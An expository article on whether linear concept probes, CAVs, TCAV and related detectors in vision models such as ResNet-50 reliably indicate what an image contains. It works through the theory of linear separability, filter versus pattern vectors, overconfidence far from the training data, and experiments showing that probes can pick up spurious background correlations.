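# Do Concept Probes in Vision Models Reliably Show What Is in an Image?

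## What a concept probe is and what it would mean to trust one

A concept probe is a small classifier that takes the internal activity of a vision model and outputs a score for something a person can name, such as "stripes", "car" or "bone spur". Vision models are neural networks that turn the pixels of an image into a category, a match with a caption or an answer to a question, computing many thousands of unlabeled numbers along the way. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, build probes to connect those numbers to human words. They use the scores to explain a model's predictions, look for bias, detect images altered to fool the model, and build classifiers whose intermediate steps a radiologist can read and correct. In many of these uses, researchers assume that a high score for "car" is related to cars.

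### From a photograph to a score

Take a photograph of a car parked on a street and give it to ResNet-50, a widely used network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The photograph goes in as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of earlier layers. By the last group of layers the photograph has become a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at every position, or 100,352 in all. These numbers are the layer's activations for this photograph. Written out as one long list they form a vector, z. (Some researchers first add up the 49 grid positions, which leaves a shorter z of 2,048 numbers.)

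A linear probe has one weight for every entry of z. Call the list of weights v. Multiply each activation by its weight, add up the products, add a constant b, and the result is the concept score:

score = v·z + b

The threshold is usually zero, so a positive score means "car" and a negative one means "no car". Suppose the layer had only three activations, z = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), and the probe had weights v = (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) and constant b = −1.2. The score would be 1.6 − 0.15 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.75, which means "car". Many probes then use the logistic function to convert the score to a number between 0 and 1, in this case about 0.68. That looks like a probability, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that 68% of photographs with this score contain a car.

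The activation vectors that score zero form a flat boundary through the space of possible activations. The vector v is at right angles to that boundary and points to the "car" side, where the score grows with distance from the boundary.

Linear probes of this kind go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio trained each probe separately and left the network unchanged. When they trained probes on ResNet-50 to predict the network's own 1,000 categories, the error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they probed. Deeper layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than its pixels do, but a linear classifier can extract that information more easily, and a probe measures how easily. Alain and Bengio also noted that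 a probe can be trained on any labels, not only the network's own categories.

### Where the weights come from

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned that remark into a method. To get a probe for "car", an analyst collects a positive set of photographs with cars and a negative set, typically of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. With logistic regression, a standard choice, training adjusts v and b until the squeezed score is close to 1 for the positive images and close to 0 for the negative ones. Kim and colleagues called the resulting v a concept activation vector, or CAV. The network need not have had "car" among its training labels. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from an image search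 engine were enough.

The example images alone define the concept. A probe can learn any difference between the two sets of photographs, so if most of the car pictures show streets and most of the random ones don't, it can separate them by detecting asphalt. The negative images matter as much as the positive ones. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found, in work on skin lesions, that choosing different negative images could substantially change what a CAV meant.

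The training sets also tend to be small relative to the number of activations. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) built probes on ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. Every probe classified all its training images correctly. But because there are many more activations than images, many different vectors can separate the training set without error, and the training algorithm partly determines which one results. Only images held back from training can show whether a probe has learned anything general.

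A simpler method, which needs no trained classifier, subtracts the average activation of the negative images from that of the positive images, giving v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. A natural threshold is the midpoint between the two averages along v, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found gave the highest accuracy. *ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the image regions that matter to a prediction, builds its CAVs this way on the grounds that they are more robust to perturbations than trained classifiers.

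### Other detectors that do the same job

A CAV represents a concept across a whole layer. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), separates such layer-level methods from those that look for a concept in a single neuron. The best-known single-neuron method is *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017). They ran a network on a large collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions. They then compared the areas above the threshold with the areas marked for each concept, dividing their overlap by their combined area. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded the low cutoff of 0.04.

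Single neurons often fire for unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that fires for both cellphones and rulers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate such mixtures. Its encoder turns the activation vector z into a longer list of features, a = σ(W(z − c)), where W and c are learned and σ sets most entries to zero. Its decoder rebuilds z from the few nonzero features. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt z and the number or size of active features. It uses no human labels, so people have to name the features afterwards. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* by treating a feature as firing whenever it is above zero and looking for the features whose firings best match human annotations.

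CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, can be used to build a detector without any example images. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector, and another part does the same for a text. The concept score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how closely their directions match. To look for cars, one encodes the text "A photo of a car." *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) points out that the text part in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier, so v comes from a sentence. The standard procedure compares several captions and picks the best match. There is no b, so anyone who wants a yes or no for "car" alone has to choose a threshold. Labels can also be ambiguous. Given only the word "crane", CLIP has no way to separate the bird from the machine.

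In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built the probe into the network. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first computes a score for each item on a fixed list of concepts and then predicts the final class from those scores alone. Their bird classifier scores 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and uses the scores to choose among 200 species. Someone who spots a wrong attribute can correct it, which can change the predicted species.

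### Prediction, alignment and use

"The probe works" can mean several things. It may mean that the score predicts the concept, so that many images with a high score contain a car and few with a low score do. We can check this by counting, but the result depends on which images we include.

It may also mean that the score responds to the car and not to something that tends to accompany cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call this concept alignment. The road in the photograph has a spurious correlation with cars, meaning that it predicts "car" in the data without being part of a car. A road detector can predict cars rather well on street photographs, but it will fire on an empty road and miss a car in a showroom. In an example they offer partly as reassurance, Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, plausibly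 because the vector had picked up the suits and ties in the CEO photographs, which have little to do with who runs a company.

According to Klotz and colleagues, a test of alignment requires changing the concept in the image, holding everything else constant, and checking whether the detector's output changes in the expected direction. Counting correct detections on ordinary photographs cannot replace this test, because those photographs also contain other things that usually appear with the concept, and the detector may be responding to those instead.

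Finally, "the probe works" may mean that the model uses the concept when it makes its own decision. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probes for language models, explains that a probe's success does not establish this, because the probe is trained separately from the model and its performance reflects what information the activations contain, whether or not the model uses it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about high probe accuracy.

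Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show how far the two can come apart. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artifact, so it had no chance to learn to rely on it. Then they pasted the artifact into test images, more and more often into those of melanoma. As the correlation between artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artifact rose too, up to 12% of the total over all the concepts and classes in the audit. (In a CBM the final prediction does depend on the concept scores, by construction. Whether those scores respond to the named concepts is still open.)

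Kim and colleagues designed a separate measure of whether a model uses a concept, called TCAV ("testing with CAVs"). Given a photograph of a zebra and the CAV v for "striped", it tests whether moving the photograph's activations z a tiny step in the direction v raises the model's output for "zebra". The sensitivity is S = ∇h(z)·v, where ∇h(z) is the gradient of h, the zebra output as a function of the layer's activations. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with S above zero. A score near 1 means that moving towards "striped" nearly always favours "zebra", a score near 0 means that it almost never does, and a score near 0.5 suggests no consistent influence. Since even a random set of images yields some vector, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images and keep the result only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

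The sensitivity formula contains neither v·z nor b, so a high TCAV score for stripes does not show which photographs have stripes in them. Any fault in v also affects the score. Nicolson and colleagues warn that if the vector mixes "striped" with a second concept, the TCAV score will mix their effects too. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) trace another weakness to the score's reliance on the sign of S alone. When a concept has little influence, S stays close to zero, tiny fluctuations flip its sign, and more example images do not fix the problem.

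Schnoor and colleagues ask whether the network encodes a concept, which they answer with the classifier's accuracy, and whether it uses the concept, which they answer with TCAV. They don't treat alignment as a separate question. But anyone who wants to know what is in the picture needs to ask about prediction and alignment, and can ignore whether the network uses the concept.

### Counting errors, and why accuracy became the usual check

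Prediction has a standard vocabulary. Here are invented counts for a "car" detector on 1,000 photographs:

| | Car in the image | No car in the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Detector stays silent | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all images that contain the concept, here 10%. Recall is the share of car images on which the detector fires, 80 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of carless images on which it fires, 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of firings that are correct: 80 out of 170, or 47%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.59. (The overlap ratio in *Network Dissection* converts directly into an F1 over pixels, and the bar of 0.04 comes to about 0.08.)

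Readers of concept scores usually want to know the precision, which is how often an image contains a car when the car detector fires. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all images that contain cars. With recall at 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, precision is 89% when half the images contain cars and about 7% when one in a hundred does. The same effect occurs with real detectors on ordinary photographs.

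The detector in the table gets 89% of all images right, which is its accuracy. A detector that never fires would get 90%, because only one image in ten contains a car. Researchers therefore often test probes on equal numbers of images with and without the concept, so that guessing scores 50%. On such a balanced set, the detector in the table would score 85%, within the range of 80 to 95% that Nicolson and colleagues give as typical for CAV classifiers. But when only one image in ten contains a car, it is wrong more than half the times it fires.

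Accuracy on held-out images nonetheless became the usual check on a concept vector. Analysts need some check because any two sets of images produce a vector, whether or not it is meaningful, and this one is easy to run because whoever trained the probe already has labelled images to set aside. Kim and colleagues used held-out accuracy to estimate at which layers a network has learned a concept, and found that colours were easy to decode throughout the network while objects became easier to decode in later layers. Koh and colleagues used it to estimate how well a bottleneck model's concepts align with the true ones. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues list eight papers from 2018 to 2025 that judge the quality of CAVs this way.

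Low accuracy is a good reason to discard a probe, but high accuracy is less reliable evidence of alignment. Koh and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still score well if the held-out images share the skew of the training images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues have since shown by experiment that this happens with ordinary probes.

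## Theory: what a linear probe's score does and does not guarantee

A probe's perfect score on its training images means almost nothing, because a flat boundary can separate a small set of images whatever their labels. For example, if three points in a plane do not all lie on one line, a straight line can always put the points labeled "car" on one side and the rest on the other. Four points can be labeled in 16 ways, but a straight line can produce at most 14 of them.

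Activation space has far more dimensions. A probe separates N training images if its weights give every car image a score of exactly +1 and every other image a score of exactly −1. This requires solving N equations of the form v·z + b = ±1, with d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the constant b). If N is no larger than d + 1, a solution exists for every possible labelling, except in special cases such as two identical images with different labels. With 100 training images and the 100,352 activations of ResNet-50's last group of layers, a separating probe exists for each of about 10³⁰ labellings, nearly all of which match no concept anyone could name.

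A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 also handles larger sets of images. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the exact count. For N points in d dimensions with no accidental alignments, a flat boundary through the origin can produce

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

of the 2ᴺ possible labellings, where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1. (The constant b counts as one extra dimension.) Now suppose someone labels the images by flipping a coin. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a textbook, derives from Cover's theorem that a boundary can separate, on average, about twice as many such points as there are dimensions. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) adds that the change from "almost always" to "almost never" becomes abrupt when d is large. For the shorter list of 2,048 activations, the formula gives a 98% chance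 of perfect separation with 3,970 coin-flip labels and a 2% chance with 4,230.

Held-out images are a better test, since a probe trained on labels assigned by coin flip would get about half of them right. The 148 object probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained averaged 81% on held-out images. So they had learned some real difference between images with the object and images without it, though we can't tell from the accuracy which difference it was.

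### Many vectors fit the same images

With 100 images and 100,352 activations, there are at least 100,252 independent directions u for which u·z = 0 on every training image. Adding any such u to v leaves all the training scores unchanged but can change the score on a new photograph by any amount.

Gradient descent that starts from zero weights only adds multiples of the training activations, so the learned vector has no component along these invisible directions. Many separating vectors remain, and different algorithms reach different ones. According to Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, plain stochastic gradient descent converges toward the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets, while Adam, a popular variant that adapts its step size for each weight, reaches a markedly different vector. To illustrate how much the vector can vary, Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, rotated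 a concept vector on two- and three-dimensional data. The classification loss stayed low over a considerable range of angles, and the effect was stronger in three dimensions.

Perfect separation also makes the size of the score arbitrary. If v and b separate the training images, so do 2v and 2b, with the same boundary and a lower training loss. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights therefore has no finite best solution, and the weights keep growing until the software stops. A photograph with a score of 0.75 gets a "probability" of 0.68. Doubling v and b raises this to 0.82, and multiplying them by ten instead raises it above 0.999, although the photograph and the boundary stay the same. A penalty stops the growth, but the scale then depends on the penalty's strength. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used no penalty and interpreted only the direction of v.

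### The best weights can point away from the concept

More images remove much of this slack. They don't remove another problem, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described for brain recordings. Suppose a layer has just two activations:

z₁ = s + n

z₂ = n

Here s is the concept, which is +1 if the photograph contains a car and −1 if it doesn't, and n is noise unrelated to cars. In the brain-recording version, n was a heartbeat that both sensors picked up. For photographs, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests lighting, weather or an object that blocks the view. In this example, n is brightness relative to its average.

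The best weights are (1, −1). A probe with these weights never makes a mistake, because z₁ − z₂ = s whatever the brightness. For example, a dark photograph of a car with n = −3 has activations (−2, −3). The first activation alone would suggest "no car", but the difference is 1, correctly indicating a car.

When a car appears, z₁ rises by 2 and z₂ doesn't change. Brightness averages zero in both groups, so the class averages are μ⁺ = (1, 0) and μ⁻ = (−1, 0), and their difference points along (1, 0). The best weights point 45° away from that direction. Someone who read the weights as a description of the concept would conclude that z₂ matters as much as z₁ and responds to the absence of cars, but z₂ contains no information about cars.

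Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter and the direction in which the concept changes the activations a pattern. A filter has to both amplify the concept and cancel the noise, and cancelling the noise can make it point in a very different direction from the pattern. In another of their examples, the two class averages differ only in the first activation, but correlated noise makes the best weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative activation gets twice the weight of the informative one. This weighting is correct, because using both activations instead of only the first raises the correlation between the score and the true class from 0.83 to 0.92.

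They also recover the pattern from the filter by computing the covariance of each activation with the probe's score. In the brightness example, the score equals s, so the covariance is 1 for z₁ and 0 for z₂, which gives the pattern (1, 0). In matrix form, the pattern is proportional to Σv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The filter and pattern therefore point in the same direction if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

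### When the noise stops cancelling

The weights (1, −1) work because the same n appears in both activations. Now let the brightness in z₂ become independent of the brightness in z₁, as might happen if the new photographs come from a different camera or contain lighting that affects the two activations separately. Write z₂ = n′, where n′ varies as much as n but has no connection with it. The probe's score becomes

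z₁ − z₂ = s + n − n′

The subtraction no longer removes any noise. It adds a second helping, and the variance of the noise in the score is now twice that of n. If n and n′ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the error rates are as follows:

| Vector | Noise shared | Noise independent |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights on the original data, (1, −1) | 0% | 24% |
| Difference of class means, (1, 0) | 16% | 16% |

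The probe (1, −1), which was perfect, now makes more errors than one that ignores z₂. In this example, (1, −1) makes fewer errors only when the correlation between the two noises is above 0.5. A held-out set with the original noise structure could not reveal this weakness, because the probe would score 100% on it.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how much the error rises in a general version of this model when z₂ is shuffled between images. Shuffling keeps the overall distribution of z₂ but breaks its link with the noise in z₁. The expected squared error of the best linear rule rises by twice the variance of z₂ times the square of its weight. So the more weight a probe puts on an activation purely to cancel noise, the more its error rises if the cancelling fails.

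### Which vector for which purpose

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction between filters and patterns to concept activation vectors (CAVs). Their pattern-CAV comes from a regression that predicts each activation from the concept label, rather than the label from the activations. For yes-or-no labels, this reduces to μ⁺ − μ⁻, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

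They also proved that ordinary training prefers the diverging vector. Put the concept along (1, 0), give both activations independent noise of variance σ², and add shared noise in the direction (sin φ, cos φ). All weight vectors of the form (1, w) keep the two class averages equally far apart. The one with the least noise in its scores has

w = −sin φ cos φ / (σ² + cos² φ)

Logistic regression and support vector machines, another common type of linear classifier, both favour less noise when the gap between the averages is the same. At φ = 45° and σ² = 0.5, the best w is −0.5. As the independent noise shrinks to zero, w approaches −1, which matches the brightness example.

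The direction of v also depends on the units of the activations. If we multiply one activation by 1,000, unpenalised logistic regression divides its weight by 1,000 and produces exactly the same scores, but v turns away from the rescaled activation. The corresponding entry of the pattern-CAV is multiplied by 1,000, as is the concept's effect on that activation.

Pahde and colleagues recommend filters for deciding whether a concept is present in an image, and patterns for tasks that need the concept's direction, such as TCAV or removing a concept from a model. Their measurements on trained networks support this. In one of their constructed examples, the model's output does not depend on the concept, so TCAV should measure zero sensitivity. The pattern-CAV gives zero at every angle of the noise, but a filter gives a sensitivity that can be positive or negative depending on the angle.

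The filter is therefore the natural choice for someone who only wants to know what is in the picture, as long as new images have the same noise structure as the training images. If the noise structure might differ, the filter's advantage could shrink or reverse, as in the table.

Neither vector reliably excludes things that tend to appear with the concept, such as roads in photographs of cars. Wilming and colleagues distinguish suppressors, like brightness here, which have no statistical relation to the concept, from confounders, which have one. Suppose a third activation is 1 if there is a road and 0 if there isn't, and that roads appear in 80% of the car photographs and 20% of the others. The averages of that activation then differ by 0.6, so the pattern-CAV includes it. Taking differences of averages removes only the influence of things that are equally common in both sets.

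### The vector depends on the images without the concept

The choice of negative images affects the difference of means through μ⁻. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, made this exact by treating the CAV as a random quantity. An analyst draws n⁺ images with the concept and n⁻ without it, and a different draw would have given a different vector. For the difference of means, the average vector over all possible draws, and the spread around it, are

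E[v] = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Cov(v) = Σ⁺/n⁺ + Σ⁻/n⁻

where μ and Σ are now the mean and covariance of the whole population of images from which each set comes.

The second formula describes chance variation, which more images can reduce. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied the usual situation, in which the concept images are few and fixed and the random images are plentiful. They proved that under mild conditions the variance of a CAV from logistic regression falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. On ResNet-50, the variance of the CAVs for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" fell at this rate as N went from 10 to 300. The variance of difference-of-means CAVs also falls in proportion to 1/N, and in their test on tabular data this method gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time.

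Treating the concept images as fixed ignores the variation that comes from which concept images were chosen. *α-TCAV*, by Schnoor and colleagues, treats both the concept images and the negative images as random samples. This seems closer to what a sceptical reader wants to know, which is whether another analyst with different pictures of stripes would have got the same vector. With 50 images in each set and equal covariances, the vector's variance is proportional to 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Using 5,000 negative images reduces the sum to about 0.02, but adding more can't bring it below 0.02 because the 50 concept images still contribute 1/50.

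In the first formula, the expected vector depends on where the negatives come from, and collecting more images doesn't remove that dependence. Suppose the positive mean is (1, 0). An analyst who takes negatives from a general photo collection with mean (−1, 0) gets an expected vector of (2, 0). Another who uses indoor photographs with mean (−1, −2) gets (2, 2), which is 45° away. With a million images each, both would get stable vectors, still about 45° apart. The limit in Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem depends in the same way on the source of the random images. Repeating the procedure with new random draws from one collection tests for sampling variation but can't detect this difference.

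Classification accuracy does little to help choose between the two. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, which Schnoor and colleagues argue is realistic for network activations, the error rate at a given threshold depends only on the base rate and the mean and variance of the scores in each group. Vectors that point in very different directions can produce the same means and variances, and therefore the same error rate.

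Their analysis also makes the contrast between filters and patterns less sharp. Ridge regression is a linear classifier with an adjustable penalty on large weights. With balanced sets, its weights approach a rescaled difference of means as the penalty grows. The penalty strength, which many users leave at its default, can therefore move the weights from roughly (1, −1) towards roughly (1, 0).

Because a probe depends on its example images, someone who wants a particular answer can manipulate them. Schnoor and colleagues demonstrated a worst case on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They chose a sign for each of three image classes and optimised the CAV to push the TCAV sensitivities away from those signs. This attack works directly on activations, so it is less practical than swapping a few photographs. But *GCAV* (2025) showed that altering the example images can also have a large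 effect. An attack on the images for "dotted" raised that concept's TCAV score for "zebra" from 0.52 to 0.96 at one layer. Both attacks targeted explanations of a model's decisions, and neither study measured how often the probe then detected the concept correctly. But the concept score v·z uses the same v, so anyone reading it has reason to ask where the examples came from.

### Scores measure relative closeness

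Suppose the vector is exactly right, and the negative images are beyond reproach. What does a high score tell us about one photograph?

Compare the photograph's activations z with the two class means. The squared distance to the negative mean is

‖z − μ⁻‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 μ⁻·z + ‖μ⁻‖²

and the squared distance to the positive mean is the same expression with μ⁺ in place of μ⁻. Subtract the second from the first. The term ‖z‖² appears in both and cancels, leaving

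‖z − μ⁻‖² − ‖z − μ⁺‖² = 2(μ⁺ − μ⁻)·z + ‖μ⁻‖² − ‖μ⁺‖²

The right-hand side is a weight vector times z plus a constant, so it is a linear probe. Its weights are twice the difference of the means, and its score is zero halfway between them. The score is how much closer z is, in squared distance, to the average car image than to the average carless one. Because ‖z‖² cancels, the score does not measure how far z is from both.

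With μ⁺ = (1, 0) and μ⁻ = (−1, 0), the score works out to 4z₁. Here are three photographs:

| Activations | Squared distance to negative mean | Squared distance to positive mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (5, 0) | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| (1, 10) | 104 | 100 | 4 |

The photograph at (1, 0) is exactly at the average of the car images. The one at (5, 0) is four units from that average and scores five times as high. The one at (1, 10) is ten units from the average, in a direction unrelated to the difference between the groups, and gets the same score as the one at (1, 0).

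Converting scores to probabilities doesn't change this. If each group is normally distributed around its mean with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the groups are equally common, the correct probability of "car" is the logistic function of half the score. That gives 88% for the first photograph, 99.995% for the second and 88% for the third. These probabilities are correct if every photograph comes from one of the two groups. But under the car group's own distribution, the density at (5, 0) is about 1/3,000 of the density at the centre, and at (1, 10) it is smaller than 10⁻²¹ of it. A point that is very unlikely under the car group's distribution can still get a high probability of "car", because it is even less likely under the other group's.

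This holds for trained weights as well as for differences of means. Wilming and colleagues show that if the noise is correlated in the same way in both groups, the best linear rule compares Mahalanobis distances, which measure each step relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. The squared term cancels here too. Any linear score is a difference of squared distances to two points that mirror each other across the boundary, although those points need not be averages of any data. A step at right angles to v never changes the score, and with 100,352 activations there are 100,351 independent directions for such a step.

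CLIP uses cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of z. Measured against the direction (1, 0), the photograph at (1, 10) drops to 0.10, while the ones at (1, 0) and (5, 0) both get 1.00. Cosine similarity therefore lowers the score of a photograph that lies far to the side of the direction, but not of one that lies far along it.

### High confidence far from the training data

Moving further from the training images can raise the score. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks, moving far enough in almost any direction pushes the confidence in some class towards 100%.

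The family consists of networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region its outputs are linear functions of the input. Because the regions are finite in number and have no dents, a straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters one that it never leaves. Along the rest of the line, each class's output changes at a constant rate. One class's output grows fastest, and its lead over the others increases without limit. The softmax function, which turns the outputs into probabilities, therefore gives that class a probability that approaches 1. The proof needs only that no two classes have identical linear weights in the region.

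The theorem applies to a concept probe on a ReLU network unless the probe's score is constant in the outermost region. If we treat "car" and "no car" as two classes with outputs v·z + b and 0, the probe and the network up to the probed layer together form a ReLU network with two outputs. The predicted probability of a car then approaches 0 or 1 along almost any line.

Rescaling the probabilities doesn't help, because a lead that grows without limit still grows without limit after it is divided by a constant. Hein and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, letting the classifier abstain when its confidence is low doesn't help either.

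The theorem has a limit, which they acknowledge. Pixel values lie between fixed bounds, so no real image is infinitely far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also notes that bounded inputs rule out arbitrarily high confidence. This restriction is fair, but it offers little reassurance about probes. The photograph at (5, 0) reached 99.995% confidence at a distance of only four units, and the bounds on pixels don't guarantee that activations stay closer than that to the training images, so how far they stray in practice has to be measured.

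Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of terms that fade with the distance to each training example. Far from all the examples every term is close to zero, and with K classes each one gets a probability of about 1/K. They also propose a remedy for ReLU networks. During training, half of the images in each batch are noise, and the network incurs a penalty for confident predictions on them. A stronger version first searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point with the most confident prediction and applies the penalty there. (On their tests this reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated images, at little cost in ordinary accuracy.)

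That remedy changes the network, but concept probes are usually meant to study a network as it is. Retraining the probe alone cannot produce the same effect. If a linear score falls in one direction, it must rise in the opposite one, so no choice of v and b gives low scores everywhere far from the car images. An analyst can instead report the distance to the positive mean alongside the score. In the example, the distances would be 0, 4 and 10. Another option is a curved boundary, as in the concept activation regions that Wenkmann and Garreau included in their comparison. The computing time for these regions grew with the square of the number of random images, while the time for linear probes grew in proportion to that number.

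## Controlled experiments: whether probes learn the concept or things that accompany it

*LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) used the standard measure, accuracy on held-out images, to estimate whether a CAV "faithfully represents" its concept. The images came from Broden, the annotated collection behind *Network Dissection*. Ordinary CAVs scored between 65% and 73% on nine networks. The paper's own method, which also trains on CLIP's scores, raised accuracy for ResNet-50 from 71% to 76%. This gain could come from better recognition of the concepts or of their usual surroundings. To find out which, an experimenter has to vary the concept independently of its surroundings.

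### A car probe trained without cars

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the concept from the training images altogether. Their 148 objects are those that appear in at least 150 Broden images and fill at least 1% of the image area, and the probes read ResNet-50's last group of layers. For an object such as "car", the procedure was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with cars and 50 without.
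2. Run that probe on other carless images until it has given a positive score to 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe, with those 50 false positives labelled "car" and the original 50 negative images labelled "no car".
4. Test both probes on the same new images, 100 with cars and 100 without.

The second probe's training set contains no cars. Across all the objects, probes trained without their target object still averaged 74% accuracy on the test images, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes' weight vectors for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

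The false positives for "car" tended to show roads and buildings, and those for "building" tended to show sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also generated synthetic images whose activations matched the car vector as closely as possible. The images contained vegetation and segments of road. When they subtracted the part of the car vector that lay along the second vector, these features became much fainter. (At a similarity of 0.62, that part accounts for 38% of the vector's squared length.)

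They conclude that probes can reach high accuracy "while relying entirely on spurious correlations", and that a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy also comes from such correlations. But they used the first probe to select the second one's training images, which makes both numbers harder to interpret.

### What the second probe inherits from the first

Some of the similarity comes from how the false positives are selected. Every false positive has a positive score on the first probe, so on average the false positives lie further along v than other carless images. A second probe that separates them from other images will therefore tend to point in a similar direction to v, whatever v represents.

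Suppose the activations are pure noise, with equal variance in 100 independent directions. If we choose any direction, collect 50 images that score more than one standard deviation above average along it, and subtract the mean of 50 random images from their mean, the resulting vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the chosen direction. With 2,048 independent directions, the similarity falls to about 0.17. Real activations are correlated, so the effective number of directions is smaller than the number of activations, but we don't know by how much. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0.62 similarity comes from roads and how much from the way the images were selected. A good control would train a probe on random labels, collect its false positives, and measure the similarity again. Sinks and toilets are a weaker control because neither probe selected the other's training images.

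The two probes also share their 50 negative images. Nicolson and colleagues, working with photographs of skin lesions, found signs that this alone can make vectors more alike. They trained probes for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", and used images without vascular structures as negatives for both. The two concepts are opposites, but their vectors had a similarity of 0.11, while "regular vascular structures" had zero or negative similarity with every other concept. The pattern disappeared when they used random images as negatives.

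A different problem with the 74% accuracy is that false positives may resemble the concept. The false positives for "dog" tended to show other animals, and fur and four legs are parts of a dog, not its surroundings. A probe for "furry animal" is poorly aligned with "dog", but it would be odd to say that it relies entirely on spurious correlations. Similarly, a photograph without a car might get a high car score because it shows a bus, whose wheels and windows activate some of the same features. A probe can therefore learn part of a concept from images that don't contain the concept. Choosing carless street photographs by their annotations, without using the first probe, would better test how accurate a probe can be when it learns only from scenery.

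The experiment still shows that a probe can classify cars with 74% accuracy after training on no cars. An accuracy in the seventies is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects cars rather than streets or buses. Ordinary probes did only seven points better, at 81%. Huang and colleagues measured a slightly lower accuracy, 71%, for ordinary CAVs on ResNet-50, although the two studies used different lists of concepts and selected their images differently. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary probe gets 24 of its 31 points above chance from things that accompany cars, because two probes can reach similar accuracies by using different features.

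### Changing the background

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested the probes by changing the test images. They cut out objects, using the outlines that come with Broden, and pasted them onto random backgrounds that did not contain the concept, so a horse might end up on a beach. They call accuracy on these images hard accuracy. An ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, so it kept less than a sixth of its advantage over guessing.

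This is stronger evidence than the false-positive experiment because the images were chosen without using a probe. But a cut-out horse has unnatural edges and lighting, which may cause some of the loss.

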